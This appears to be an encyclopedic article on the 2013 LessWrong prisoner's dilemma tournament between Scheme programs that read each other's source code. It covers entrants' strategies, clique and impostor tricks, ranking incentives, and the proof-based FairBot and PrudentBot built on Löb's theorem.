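
HonoreDB had planned a more elaborate program, but bugs kept it from working properly in some versions of Scheme. HonoreDB hastily cut it down to the copied move and the two simulations against a disguised DefectBot, and had no time to add what they called "obvious safeguards".

Sniffnoy noticed that the program contained a sleep command but no threads or timers. Without a timer, it could not stop a slow simulation, so it ran out of time against Quinn's program.

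Unlike BloodyShrimp's program, HonoreDB's exploited CooperateBots, which should have earned it 9 points from the three in the field. But that meant it failed the JusticeBots' test. It scored 23 points in the original run and averaged 26.43, barely more than the CooperateBots.

### Judging opponents by their words

SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot came last in both the original run and the repeat runs. It searched its opponent's code for "quine", "eval" and "thread", and cooperated if it found "quine" or none of the three words. It presumably defected against at least some of the programs that contained "eval" or "thread" but not "quine".

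These words are weak evidence of how an opponent will behave. Writing a quine suggests that an entrant wanted to simulate the game between the two programs, but selbram's program did this and still defected against everybody. Code with none of the words could belong to a CooperateBot, a DefectBot or a random program. Defecting would have earned one more point against any of them.

Under the scoring formula, a program scores 20 only if it cooperated or failed exactly twice as often as its opponents cooperated with it. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot probably cooperated twice for each time an opponent cooperated with it, since a text search is unlikely to crash or run out of time. It would also have scored 20 if it and its opponents had defected in every game.

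Sniffnoy's unfinished program was meant to estimate its influence on the opponent's move, and would have analyzed code much more carefully. But such a program has to handle every feature of Scheme that an opponent might use. Sniffnoy planned to treat some features it could not handle as signs of defection. Alexei's entry contained a kind of loop that Sniffnoy had not prepared for and that would have broken the program. BloodyShrimp warned that defecting against unfamiliar features would cause too many mutual defections in a field with many MimicBots.

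Running an opponent's code avoids most of the work of analysing it. One commenter thought the task required a program that could understand code well enough to recognise, for example, that an always-true condition made no difference. selbram replied that eval handles such cases without any analysis.

### Programming errors or the wrong opponents

After the first results, the same commenter concluded that no entrant had known how to analyse an opponent's code. BloodyShrimp called this misleading, because the field was small, defected often and was almost 20% random, which gave intelligent programs few chances to do well. The repeat runs support BloodyShrimp's view. Three of their top five programs, by selbram, BloodyShrimp and So8res, were MimicBots of some kind, although selbram's never cooperated.

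Programming errors explain some of the low scores. The programs by nshepperd and HonoreDB had known faults and came fourteenth and fifteenth in the repeat runs. Those by BloodyShrimp and So8res had no reported bugs and came fourth and fifth, averaging 6 to 8 points more. BloodyShrimp blamed little on errors apart from nshepperd's, but suspected from the formatting of the code that few entrants had much experience with Lisp.

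A commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* asked whether anyone had gone through all the programs to see if they did what their authors intended. Nobody had done this systematically. Sniffnoy's notes came closest, but Sniffnoy had not analysed in detail the four longest programs, where mistakes would have been hardest to spot.

BloodyShrimp's program averaged nearly 3 points less than Quinn's, a gap that bugs don't explain. Mowshowitz's explanation, that serious entrants had prepared for other serious entrants, fits better. A reliable test for randomness would have gained the program just under 2 points and raised its average to about 36, level with selbram's but still behind Quinn's.

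It also gave up 3 points by cooperating with the CooperateBots. The size test worked on JusticeBots only if the program cooperated with CooperateBots, which fits BloodyShrimp's reply to Mowshowitz that tricks meant for complex programs sometimes prevented a program from exploiting simple ones. As with Quinn's program, two JusticeBots in the field were enough to make up for the 3 points.

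## Recognising allies by their code

A program that reads its opponent's code without running it can't get caught in an endless simulation or be misled by a random move. The oldest program for this game does this, and cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Cooper and colleagues call it a CliqueBot and trace games between programs to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

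A commenter on *Prisoner's Dilemma with Visible Source Code*, Mennen's announcement, posted the idea as a few lines of pseudocode. In Scheme it needs a quine, because the program has to compare the opponent's code with its own:

```scheme
(lambda (x)
  ((lambda (s)
     (if (equal? x (list 'lambda '(x) (list s (list 'quote s))))
         'C
         'D))
   '(lambda (s)
      (if (equal? x (list 'lambda '(x) (list s (list 'quote s))))
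          'C
          'D))))
```

Here `equal?` compares the opponent's code with the copy that the quine rebuilds. If all 20 opponents in Mennen's tournament had submitted this program, an entrant would have scored 40 by submitting it too, and at most 20 with any other program. The commenter joked that tribalism was therefore an equilibrium.

Scheme reads code into lists before comparing it, so extra spaces and line breaks don't affect the comparison, but renaming a variable does. Each of the thousands of possible variants of a program forms an equilibrium only with its own copies.

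Another commenter wanted the comparison to ignore differences that didn't affect a program's behaviour. No program can do this perfectly, but it can ignore some of them, for example by renaming all variables in a standard order before comparing. It would then treat any pair it couldn't match as different. A third commenter pointed out that two programs only need to match up to and including the test, since a program that passes the test cooperates whatever the rest of its code does.

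### AbsolutismBot and its impostors

The LessWrong member ThrustVectoring built on this last point, calling the exact-copy program AbsolutismBot and proposing it as a wrapper around any other strategy. A wrapped program would cooperate if the first 117 characters of its opponent's code matched its own, and otherwise run the strategy inside. Entrants could then form a clique without agreeing on how to treat outsiders. One reader objected that a wrapped program gives up the chance to exploit a fellow clique member that would have cooperated anyway.

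A fairly small clique could have won in 2013. Suppose m wrapped DefectBots had joined the 21 entries. Five entries always cooperated with a DefectBot and the four random ones sometimes did, so each member would have averaged 34.4 to 35 points against the original field, plus 2 points from each other member. Quinn's program would have averaged 37.1 + m, since it would have gained only 1 point from each member. The clique would have fallen just short of Quinn's program with four members and passed it with five.

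The 117 characters don't guarantee cooperation, however. One commenter gave an example from the language C, where a program can redefine TRUE as FALSE. Scheme offers an even simpler trick. Let `same-start?` stand for the code that compares the openings, and suppose the shared text ends after `'C`. The first program below is an honest member and the second is an impostor:

```scheme
(lambda (x) (if (same-start? x) 'C 'D))

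(lambda (x) (if (same-start? x) 'C 'D) 'D)
```

A Scheme function can contain several expressions, and it returns the value of the last one. The impostor runs the test, discards the answer and returns D. Honest members detect the right opening and cooperate, so the impostor gets 3 points from each of them instead of 2. Against another impostor it gets 1 point, while an honest member would get 0. The impostor therefore scores one point more than an honest member would against every other program that carries the text, which recreates the original prisoner's dilemma.

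Another member posted a template that checked the whole program. A later, shorter version had this outline, with `matcher` standing for the code that makes the comparison:

```scheme
(let ((template '2))
  (lambda (opponent)
    (if matcher 'C 0)))
```

The matcher compares the opponent's code with the template. Where the template has a 2, the opponent's code must contain the template itself. Where it has a 0, anything is allowed, so each member can put a different strategy there, which runs only against non-members. Everything else must be identical. The impostor's extra `'D` would fail this test.

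A commenter asked whether a program could match the pattern without cooperating, or belong to two such cliques at once. No program could belong to two, because each template dictates everything outside the 0. It is harder to rule out a program that matches without cooperating. In a later LessWrong contest, one player fooled a clique's check with a character that the check and the Python interpreter read differently.

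The template's author wanted to create a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The first version was full of bugs. The repaired version recorded the program's start time, and another commenter pointed out that this was unnecessary for the matching. The author agreed that it made no measurable difference but declined to change code that was already public. Removing the line would have split the clique, since programs built on the old template would not have matched those built on the new one.

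### What the ban on copying left

One reader had predicted that people who agreed in advance to submit nearly the same clique program would win. Mennen prevented this by ruling that if an entrant used somebody else's code, that person counted as taking part in two entries. The template's author then conceded that the plan broke the rules.

The ruling didn't cover every signal. A commenter suggested that programs could cooperate with any opponent whose code contained the number 1415926535. Entrants could describe such a rule without sharing any code, but the number is even easier to fake than the 117 characters, since a program can include it whatever the rest of its code does.

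Another forum member asked to submit two programs, one likely to win and one that was merely interesting. Mennen offered to run the second against the field without ranking it or counting its games. This would have shown how the idea performed without letting the second program pass points to the first.

So8res described how to build a MimicBot and asked others to form a group with him. This was within the rules because the members shared a behaviour and wrote their own code. MimicBots of any two ranks cooperate even if their code has nothing in common, and they also cooperate with outsiders that cooperate with them. An impostor can't join by copying a piece of text, because a MimicBot responds to what its opponent does in a simulation. Unlike a clique's members, though, MimicBots have no advantage over cooperative outsiders.

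The comments on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* mention no clique that worked. The three CooperateBots were identical, but they cooperated with everybody. BloodyShrimp's program tried to recognise copies of itself by the token "LightninRoy" in their code. Mennen never ran a program against itself, so the token had no use in July. BloodyShrimp had added it in case someone else had a copy of the program. After the contest, BloodyShrimp invited entrants in any rerun with the same programs to put the token in their code. Anyone who did so could presumably have defected while BloodyShrimp's program cooperated.

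### So8res's rule and TabooBot

Before he settled on a MimicBot, So8res had tried to write a program that analysed its opponent's text. He announced that it would look for a conditional in the position that determined the opponent's answer, with C as the result of the first branch:

```scheme
(if <predicate> 'C ...)
```

If it found one, it might cooperate, depending on the condition. Otherwise it would defect. When asked why C had to come first, So8res admitted that this was arbitrary. He expected many programs to be quick to defect, so he wanted entrants to put the evidence that their program could cooperate as near the start of the code as possible.

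solipsist agreed to follow the rule, and later revealed a plan for abusing it. A program using the trick could look like this, with `hidden-strategy` standing for whatever it really does:

```scheme
(lambda (opponent)
  (let ((eq? (lambda (a b) #f)))
    (if (eq? 1 1) 'C (hidden-strategy opponent))))
```

The second line redefines `eq?` to return false for any input, so the check for whether 1 equals 1 always fails and the program goes on to the hidden part. A reader who missed the redefinition would take the program for a CooperateBot.

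So8res replied that the trick would have failed because his analyser would have detected the new `eq?`. It first rewrote all the opponent's code in Scheme's most basic forms and labelled each name according to whether it still had its standard meaning. But he had found that this helped little, because once the analyser had isolated the condition, it still had to work out whether the condition was true, which was hardly easier than working out whether the program returned C or D. He told solipsist that the MimicBot was the better idea.

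A commenter proposed a much cruder test in TabooBot, which defects if the opponent's code contains a D and cooperates otherwise. Two plain TabooBots defect against each other, because each must contain a D to return one. The commenter therefore imagined a version that referred to D indirectly, followed by opponents that did the same and stricter TabooBots that searched for indirect references.

solipsist thought a Scheme program could not produce the symbol D by itself unless the symbol was in its code, and would have to take one from its opponent. In fact, Scheme can build it from a character number:

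```scheme
(string->symbol (string (integer->char 68)))
```

The test is therefore useless against anyone who expects it. But nobody in 2013 had a reason to hide a D, and a TabooBot might have done very well. It would have cooperated with the CooperateBots, passed the JusticeBots' test because the CooperateBot they test with contains no D, and defected against almost everyone else. Quinn's program got the highest average in the repeat runs with almost exactly those moves.

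### Sniffnoy's analyser

Sniffnoy's unfinished program was meant to estimate the probability p that its own move would affect the opponent's, and to cooperate if p was at least 1/2. Under Mennen's payoffs, cooperating has a higher expected score than defecting if it raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by more than 1/2. If the opponent copies the program's move with probability p, and otherwise makes a move the program can't influence, cooperating raises the opponent's probability of cooperating by p. The program would therefore defect against CooperateBots, DefectBots and random programs, for which p is 0, and cooperate with So8res's MimicBots of rank 2 or higher.

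To find p, the analyser would have transformed the opponent's program and run the new version. For instance, a MimicBot that stops at random might contain this line:

```scheme
(if (= (random 100) 0) 'C ((eval opponent) self))
```

An ordinary run follows one branch, but the transformed program would follow both and return a record of the possibilities: a 1% chance of C and a 99% chance of a move that depends on the analyser, so p is 0.99. It would still evaluate simple conditions, so a branch that could never run, such as one that required 0 to equal 1, would not affect the record.

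The method depends on each branch returning its result. If both branches instead use Scheme's `set!` to store a result in the same variable, the second overwrites the first and the record is wrong. The entries by selbram, Alexei and So8res all changed variables with `set!`. Sniffnoy considered treating any such change as a defection, along with any call to `random` without an upper limit, such as the one in selbram's program.

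Sniffnoy later realised that the program had been estimating the wrong quantity. An opponent might, for example, flip a coin and then either copy the analyser's move or do the opposite. The analyser's move always affects the result, so p is 1 and the analyser cooperates under the rule. But the opponent cooperates half the time whatever the analyser does, so defecting earns one more point. For another contest, Sniffnoy planned to estimate how much the analyser's move changed the opponent's probability of cooperating, which gives the right answer in this case.

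### What Rice's theorem rules out

After the contest, a commenter argued that no analysis of source code is guaranteed to reveal anything interesting about an opponent unless the opponent's author wrote the code to be analysed. The argument rests on Rice's theorem. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort all possible programs into the two groups. The theorem applies to what programs do, so it's still easy to check a program's text for something like the letter D.

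Another commenter replied that the theorem still allows a program that cooperates with every CooperateBot and defects against every DefectBot. A JusticeBot does this by running the opponent once and copying its move. The theorem does rule out a program that cooperates with every CooperateBot and defects against every other program, because it would have to recognise CooperateBots perfectly.

No program can perfectly identify CooperateBots, the programs that always cooperate. For any program P, one can build an opponent that runs P for as many steps as there are characters in the code it receives, then defects if P has finished and cooperates if it hasn't. If P never finishes, this opponent always cooperates. If P does finish, the opponent defects against every program whose code is long enough. A perfect test for CooperateBots would therefore determine whether P ever finishes, and Alan Turing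 proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every P.

An entrant doesn't need a perfect test. In a single game, a program only has to predict one move, which the opponent must produce within Mennen's ten-second limit. This is hard in practice because the program has the same ten seconds to make its prediction. It can also defect in doubtful cases, as Sniffnoy meant to do against code that the analyser couldn't handle. The program then misses some chances to cooperate, but an opponent it can't analyse never exploits it.

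The commenter who had raised the theorem suggested letting entrants attach statements about their programs, with proofs that the tournament's software would check. A program could promise to cooperate with any program that verifiably made the same promise. But the commenter saw that a promise with the same meaning in different words might not count, so entrants would have to agree on the wording beforehand, just as they would have to agree on the code for the exact-copy program.

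### Whether a tournament is still a prisoner's dilemma

Before the deadline, one commenter worried that a clique might share first place. Yudkowsky asked why that wouldn't be a fair result, and the commenter compared the contest to a fight over a single escape pod. Another commenter answered that members of a clique would all cooperate with each other if they wanted points, but would pick one member and let it exploit the rest if they wanted first place.

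In a clique of m programs, the chosen member would gain m − 1 points by defecting against the others, who would lose 2 points each. The clique's total score would fall, but it would be more likely to produce the winner. In the 2013 field, a wrapped DefectBot with two such supporters would have averaged 40.4 to 41 points, compared with 40.1 for Quinn's program. Three programs could have done what otherwise took five, so the rule of one entry per person mattered even without copied code.

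A commenter argued that ranking entrants by score creates the wrong incentives for a prisoner's dilemma, and compared two cases with four programs, here called W, X, Y and Z. In the first, W and X cooperate with each other and all other pairs defect. In the second, every pair cooperates except W and Z.

| Program | Score in the first case | Score in the second case |
|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 5 |
| X | 4 | 6 |
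| Y | 3 | 6 |
| Z | 3 | 5 |

W earns more in the second case but drops from a tie for first place to a tie for third. W's player would therefore prefer the second case in a real prisoner's dilemma but the first in a tournament.

Somebody replied that most of the difference came from games W didn't play. X and Y won instead because they had improved more than W. Similarly, a chess player can win one tournament with a lower score than they had when they lost another. The commenter asked for an example in which only W's games changed.

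The first commenter found a case where scoring well conflicts with finishing first. All the programs begin by defecting against each other. Then W starts to cooperate with everybody, and every program except X cooperates with W in return. If there are N programs besides W and X, W gets 2N points and X gets N + 3 under Mennen's payoffs. With N = 2, W's score rises from 3 to 4, but X wins with 5. With N = 3 they tie, and with any larger N, W comes out ahead, so the conflict disappears when there are six or more programs in total. In a field of 21, W would beat X by 38 points to 22.

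Oesterheld reaches a similar view in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which uses Mennen's contest as one of its examples. An entrant who wants a high rank has a reason to hurt rivals, even if it means losing a few points. Oesterheld guesses that this incentive matters little in simple prisoner's dilemmas, which offer few ways to hurt rivals without losing many points, and that it matters less as the number of entrants grows. Quinn's nine-second pause was one of those few ways, and it seems to have gained Quinn almost nothing.

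Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive to hurt opponents, but Oesterheld considers it impractical because it would reward people just for entering, and an entry fee might bring the contest under gambling law. One LessWrong member had proposed paying in forum karma or funny cat pictures. Oesterheld proposes dividing the entrants into two groups at random. Each program plays only the other group but is ranked only within its own, so hurting an opponent can't improve its rank. However, each program plays about half as many opponents, which makes its score less reliable.

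Dividing the field into two groups would not stop members of a clique from sacrificing their own scores to help one chosen member. Supporters in the chosen member's group would never play it, but those in the other group could still cooperate while it defected. Each of them would give the chosen member 2 points more than mutual defection would. An organiser who used two groups would still need Mennen's limit of one entry per person.

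## The proof-based program that nobody entered

In April 2013, two months before Mennen announced the tournament, six researchers at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) workshop in Berkeley, California, worked out how programs could cooperate without comparing text or running each other's code. LessWrong members were discussing a preprint of the work while the contest was open. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes two such programs, FairBot and PrudentBot, which look for mathematical proofs to decide whether to cooperate.

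### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can describe programs because any program's text can stand for a number, which turns a claim about the program's behaviour into a claim about numbers. Writing PA ⊢ P for "PA proves P", the definition is:

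FairBot(X) = C if PA ⊢ "X(FairBot) = C", and D otherwise

FairBot's definition mentions FairBot, so the program has to be a quine.

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. FairBot cooperates with a CooperateBot, because it is easy to prove that the bot returns C, and defects against a DefectBot, because no such proof exists.

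FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, as Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft. This is hard to see because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other cooperates, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) reports that Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. The tempting but mistaken argument is that neither copy can make the first move, so both searches fail and both copies defect.

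### Löb's theorem

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P be the arithmetical statement "PA proves P". Löb's theorem is:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA can prove that P is true provided that P has a proof, then PA can prove P outright.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P → P only for statements P that it can also prove, even though □P → P only expresses trust in PA's own proofs. For example, if PA is consistent, it can't prove 0 = 1, so it can't prove "if PA proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That sentence amounts to saying that PA is consistent, so PA can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

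The proof of Löb's theorem relies on a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine reproduces itself. Let ψ be a sentence that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → P, so that ψ means "if PA proves this sentence, then P".

1. If PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → P. It can check its own proof of ψ too, so it proves □ψ, and from these two it proves P. PA can carry out this whole argument itself, so PA ⊢ □ψ → □P.
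2. By assumption, PA ⊢ □P → P. Combining this with step 1 gives PA ⊢ □ψ → P.
3. The statement □ψ → P is equivalent to ψ, so PA ⊢ ψ.
4. Since PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. With step 2, this gives PA ⊢ P.

### Why two differently written FairBots cooperate

Suppose that two people write FairBots independently. Let A be the statement "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂", and let B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". PA can prove each of the following:

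1. □A → B and □B → A. If PA proves that one FairBot cooperates, the other finds the proof and cooperates too.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two parts of step 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from steps 2 and 3.
5. A and B. This follows from step 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA therefore proves that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the half of this result that it needs, and cooperates.

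The argument uses only the rule that each program follows, so two FairBots can cooperate even if they have different variable names or are written in different programming languages. Either difference would make two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves defect against each other. The FairBots can even use different axioms, as long as both sets can prove everything provable in some shared system that is strong enough for the argument.

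FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself because it needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Swapping the two moves reverses the result, so a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, will defect against a copy of itself.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot earns 2 points against a CooperateBot, though it could safely defect and earn 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a real fault, and use a deliberately silly example to answer the objection that it is only decent to repay trust. Somebody with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it is technically a CooperateBot in a prisoner's dilemma, yet nobody would feel obliged to spread it in return.

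PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X only if it can prove two things:

- PA ⊢ "X(PrudentBot) = C"
- PA+1 ⊢ "X(DefectBot) = D"

PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom because FairBot defects against DefectBot only if it finds no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that FairBot defects, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Ruling out that proof therefore requires assuming that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. If PrudentBot used plain PA for this test, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies.

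Barasz and colleagues also prove that PrudentBot needs some test involving a third program. Suppose a proof-based program chooses its move based only on how its opponent will play against it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return. The program then cannot distinguish FairBot from a CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both.

### A simulator that replaced code with formulas

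Two of the six researchers, Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program that calculates how proof-based programs play each other. It describes each player by a formula containing □ instead of searching for proofs or running the players' code. FairBot's formula, for example, is □X(FairBot), where X(FairBot) now means "X cooperates with FairBot". Such players are called modal agents, after modal logic, which studies operators like □. According to a LessWrong post with the same title as the paper, *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, the program can find the result for any two reasonably simple modal agents.

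The calculation uses a standard way of interpreting such formulas on numbered levels. On each level, □P is true if P is true on every lower level. There are no levels below level 0, so □P is always true there, as it would be if PA were inconsistent and proved everything. PrudentBot's test against DefectBot skips level 0 because PA+1 assumes PA is consistent. After a few levels the moves stop changing, and those final moves are the result of the game.

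| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot and DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C |

On level 0, FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. If PrudentBot's test included that level, FairBot would fail it, and PrudentBot would defect against FairBot from level 1 onwards.

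Before the deadline, one LessWrong member suggested a separate tournament for modal agents using this simulator, and another supported the idea. That contest would have avoided Scheme, time limits and crashes, but entrants could have submitted only formulas.

### Why nobody entered a prover

While the tournament was open for entries, a LessWrong reader asked whether a program that looked for proofs could work within ten seconds. Another member thought such a program was a poor choice because it would have to contain a theorem prover, which is a large piece of software, and use it to prove things about the prover itself and the opponent's prover.

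In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, entrants and readers describing the programs mentioned simulations, copied moves, random numbers and word searches, but no theorem prover. nshepperd's variation on PrudentBot came closest, but it relied on simulating its opponents.

A plain search for proofs could have covered only very short ones. Suppose that proofs use 50 different symbols, and that writing and checking a candidate proof takes only one instruction. There are about 310 million strings of five symbols and 16 billion strings of six. One commenter estimated that Mennen's time limit allowed ten billion instructions, so the search would have ended before it had covered all the strings of six symbols. Real theorem provers are much more selective, but they would still have needed a complete logical description of the opponent's Scheme code.

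No computer could run FairBot as originally defined. Before it defects, it must establish that no proof of any length exists, and no algorithm can always determine this. In a workshop version of the paper, LaVictoire and colleagues therefore let their programs consult an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether a statement has a proof.

### Four hypothetical matches

The table shows how FairBot and PrudentBot would move and score under Mennen's payoffs if they had such an oracle and their opponents could simulate them without running out of time. It includes a DefectBot for comparison. Scores against the random opponent are averages because it cooperates half the time.

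| Opponent | FairBot | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates, 2 | Defects, 3 | Defects, 3 |
| DefectBot | Defects, 1 | Defects, 1 | Defects, 1 |
| Random program | Defects, 2 | Defects, 2 | Defects, 2 |
| MimicBot of rank 1 or higher | Cooperates, 2 | Defects, 1 | Defects, 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 7 |

FairBot can prove that every MimicBot will cooperate with it. The MimicBot of rank 1 copies FairBot's move against a CooperateBot, which is to cooperate. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates too, the MimicBot of rank 2 copies that move, and so on up the ranks. PrudentBot defects against a CooperateBot, so by the same chain every MimicBot defects against PrudentBot.

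PrudentBot makes the same moves as a DefectBot in all four matches. It earns more than a DefectBot only if the field contains programs like FairBot, which cooperate with PrudentBot but not with DefectBot. A lone entrant who submitted a PrudentBot in 2013 would have done a great deal of work to score roughly what a DefectBot would have, an average of about 34 points.

FairBot scores one point more than PrudentBot against each MimicBot of rank 1 or higher, and one point less against each CooperateBot, so it is the better entry if such MimicBots outnumber CooperateBots.

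### Randomness, disguise and slow opponents

The 2014 theory covers programs that always make the same move against a given opponent. It doesn't cover programs that choose at random, but a proof-based program handles them well if it cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent is certain to cooperate. No such proof exists for a program that flips a coin, so FairBot defects, which is the best response.

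Randomness does cause trouble when a cooperative program uses it. solipsist's copying program cooperates with a small probability ε before looking at its opponent, so it sometimes cooperates with a DefectBot. PrudentBot defects against the copying program because it can't prove that the program will defect against a DefectBot.

The theory also assumes that only a program's behaviour matters. Every modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA can prove that they always make the same moves. In July 2013, however, several entries reacted to the text of their opponent's source code. SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot, for example, ran a word search on it.

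Barasz and colleagues describe an agent called JustBot, which cooperates with anyone who provably cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot. But an ordinary program can exploit it by cooperating only with opponents whose text matches FairBot's.

A JusticeBot is easier to exploit, because it copies whatever its opponent does against a CooperateBot. In the discussion of Mennen's announcement, one member described a modal agent that exploits it by cooperating only with programs that provably cooperate with PrudentBot. A CooperateBot meets that condition, so the agent cooperates with it, and the JusticeBot therefore cooperates with the agent. But PrudentBot defects against CooperateBots, so the JusticeBot defects against PrudentBot, and the agent therefore defects against the JusticeBot. Quinn's program achieved the same result without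 using proofs.

A prover also needs a correct description of the language its opponent runs in. In 2013, this would have included Racket's clocks, threads and namespaces. nshepperd's program crashed because it represented eval incorrectly. The guarantee against exploitation holds only if everything the program can prove is true, so a FairBot with the same error might have "proved" that an opponent would cooperate, and then lost to it.

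The time a program spends searching for a proof can also change how its opponent behaves. A FairBot that searched for nine seconds would have been as slow to simulate as Quinn's program. HonoreDB's entry would have timed out against it too, so FairBot could not have proved that that entry would cooperate.

### Being unexploitable and finishing first

Resistance to exploitation is a poor guide to how a program will place in a tournament. DefectBot, for example, is also unexploitable. An unexploitable program never scores less than its opponent in a game, but it can still finish behind programs that lose some games and score more in others.

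Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which PrudentBot might be the best modal agent, and found several obstacles. One is that for any two modal agents that sometimes behave differently, a third cooperates with one and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore scores 1 point against TrollBot, while CooperateBot scores 2.

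Another obstacle is that modal agents have a limited ability to predict their opponents. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with some slow variants of FairBot, because its reasoning is too weak to establish that they will cooperate.

The researchers did not expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. But caa's 2013 entry, like a TrollBot, had refused to cooperate with programs that defected against a DefectBot, so a FairBot or PrudentBot would have got only 1 point from it.

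### FairBots with a limit on their proofs

Critch showed that FairBots can cooperate without an oracle. His version searches only for proofs of up to k characters, so it always finishes. He proved a form of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, and used it to show that two of these FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough. Their limits and code can differ, provided that each program's limit is higher when its opponent's code is longer. The theorem guarantees that a large enough limit exists, but not that a search up to that limit would finish within ten seconds. *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019) is the journal version of this work.

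### A FairBot against a copying program

FairBot also cooperates with εGroundedFairBot, the simulating program that solipsist had proposed in 2013. Oesterheld proved this with a single application of Löb's theorem. In the proof, G stands for εGroundedFairBot:

1. If FairBot cooperates with G, then G cooperates with FairBot, because G either cooperates at once or copies FairBot's move.
2. If PA proves that G cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot cooperates with G, by FairBot's definition.
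3. Therefore, if PA proves that G cooperates with FairBot, G does cooperate with FairBot.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that G cooperates with FairBot, so both programs cooperate.

To include random programs, Oesterheld gives each program an endless list of random bits as an extra input. Once the list is fixed, the program's move is fixed too, and proofs in PA can cover all possible lists.

He also changed PrudentBot so that it can cooperate with G. To cooperate, the new version must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot with at least a chosen probability θ. Since G defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, the two cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.01, for example, a PrudentBot with θ = 0.99 cooperates, but one with θ = 1 defects.

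This change doesn't help PrudentBot cooperate with So8res's ranked MimicBots, which already defect against DefectBot with certainty.

Oesterheld's comparison includes another program, proposed by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell in 2022. It cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", which is the condition nshepperd tried to test in 2013. Oesterheld shows that this program cooperates with FairBot, G and the modified PrudentBot. An entrant with a working version would therefore not have needed to know which of these designs the others had chosen.

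### Three entries from 2013 in a library of proofs

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, from November 2026, treats the version of FairBot with limited proofs more rigorously. The researchers specified one proof system exactly and used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to verify how the programs in their library play each other. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes a similar Lean library of nine programs.

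They also settled how FairBot plays against its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent defects. Swapping C and D throughout any proof in their system gives another valid proof of the same length, and the swap turns each program into the other. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves against each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

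PrudentBot turned out to be harder. If both of its searches have the same limit, it needs a short proof that another search of about that length will fail. This leads to the open question in logic of whether a proof system can show, in about n symbols, that none of its proofs of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. If it can't, this PrudentBot defects against FairBot and its own copies, and so loses its main advantage over DefectBot.

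The library includes three programs from Mennen's tournament: DBot, EBot and OBot. Their names match the letters Mennen gave the entries by skepsci, Devin Bayer and caa. OBot follows the odd rule that BloodyShrimp noticed in caa's program. DBot defects only if its opponent would cooperate with a DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with a DefectBot and defects against itself, as one entrant said their program did.

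If DBot is skepsci's entry, it is the last of the five programs that would always have cooperated with a DefectBot. The opposite of a JusticeBot would have been a sixth, so Watson Ladd's entry was almost certainly an ordinary JusticeBot.

The table below uses the published results to score a hypothetical round-robin tournament with Mennen's payoffs. Eight programs from the library each play the other seven once, with a large limit on proofs. The scores assume, as the researchers usually do, that proofs of failed searches are too long to find.

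| Program | When it cooperates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | It can prove that the opponent cooperates | 15 |
| OBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot and DefectBot | 14 |
| JusticeBot | The opponent cooperates with CooperateBot | 13 |
| DefectBot | Never | 11 |
| CupodBot | It can't prove that the opponent defects | 10 |
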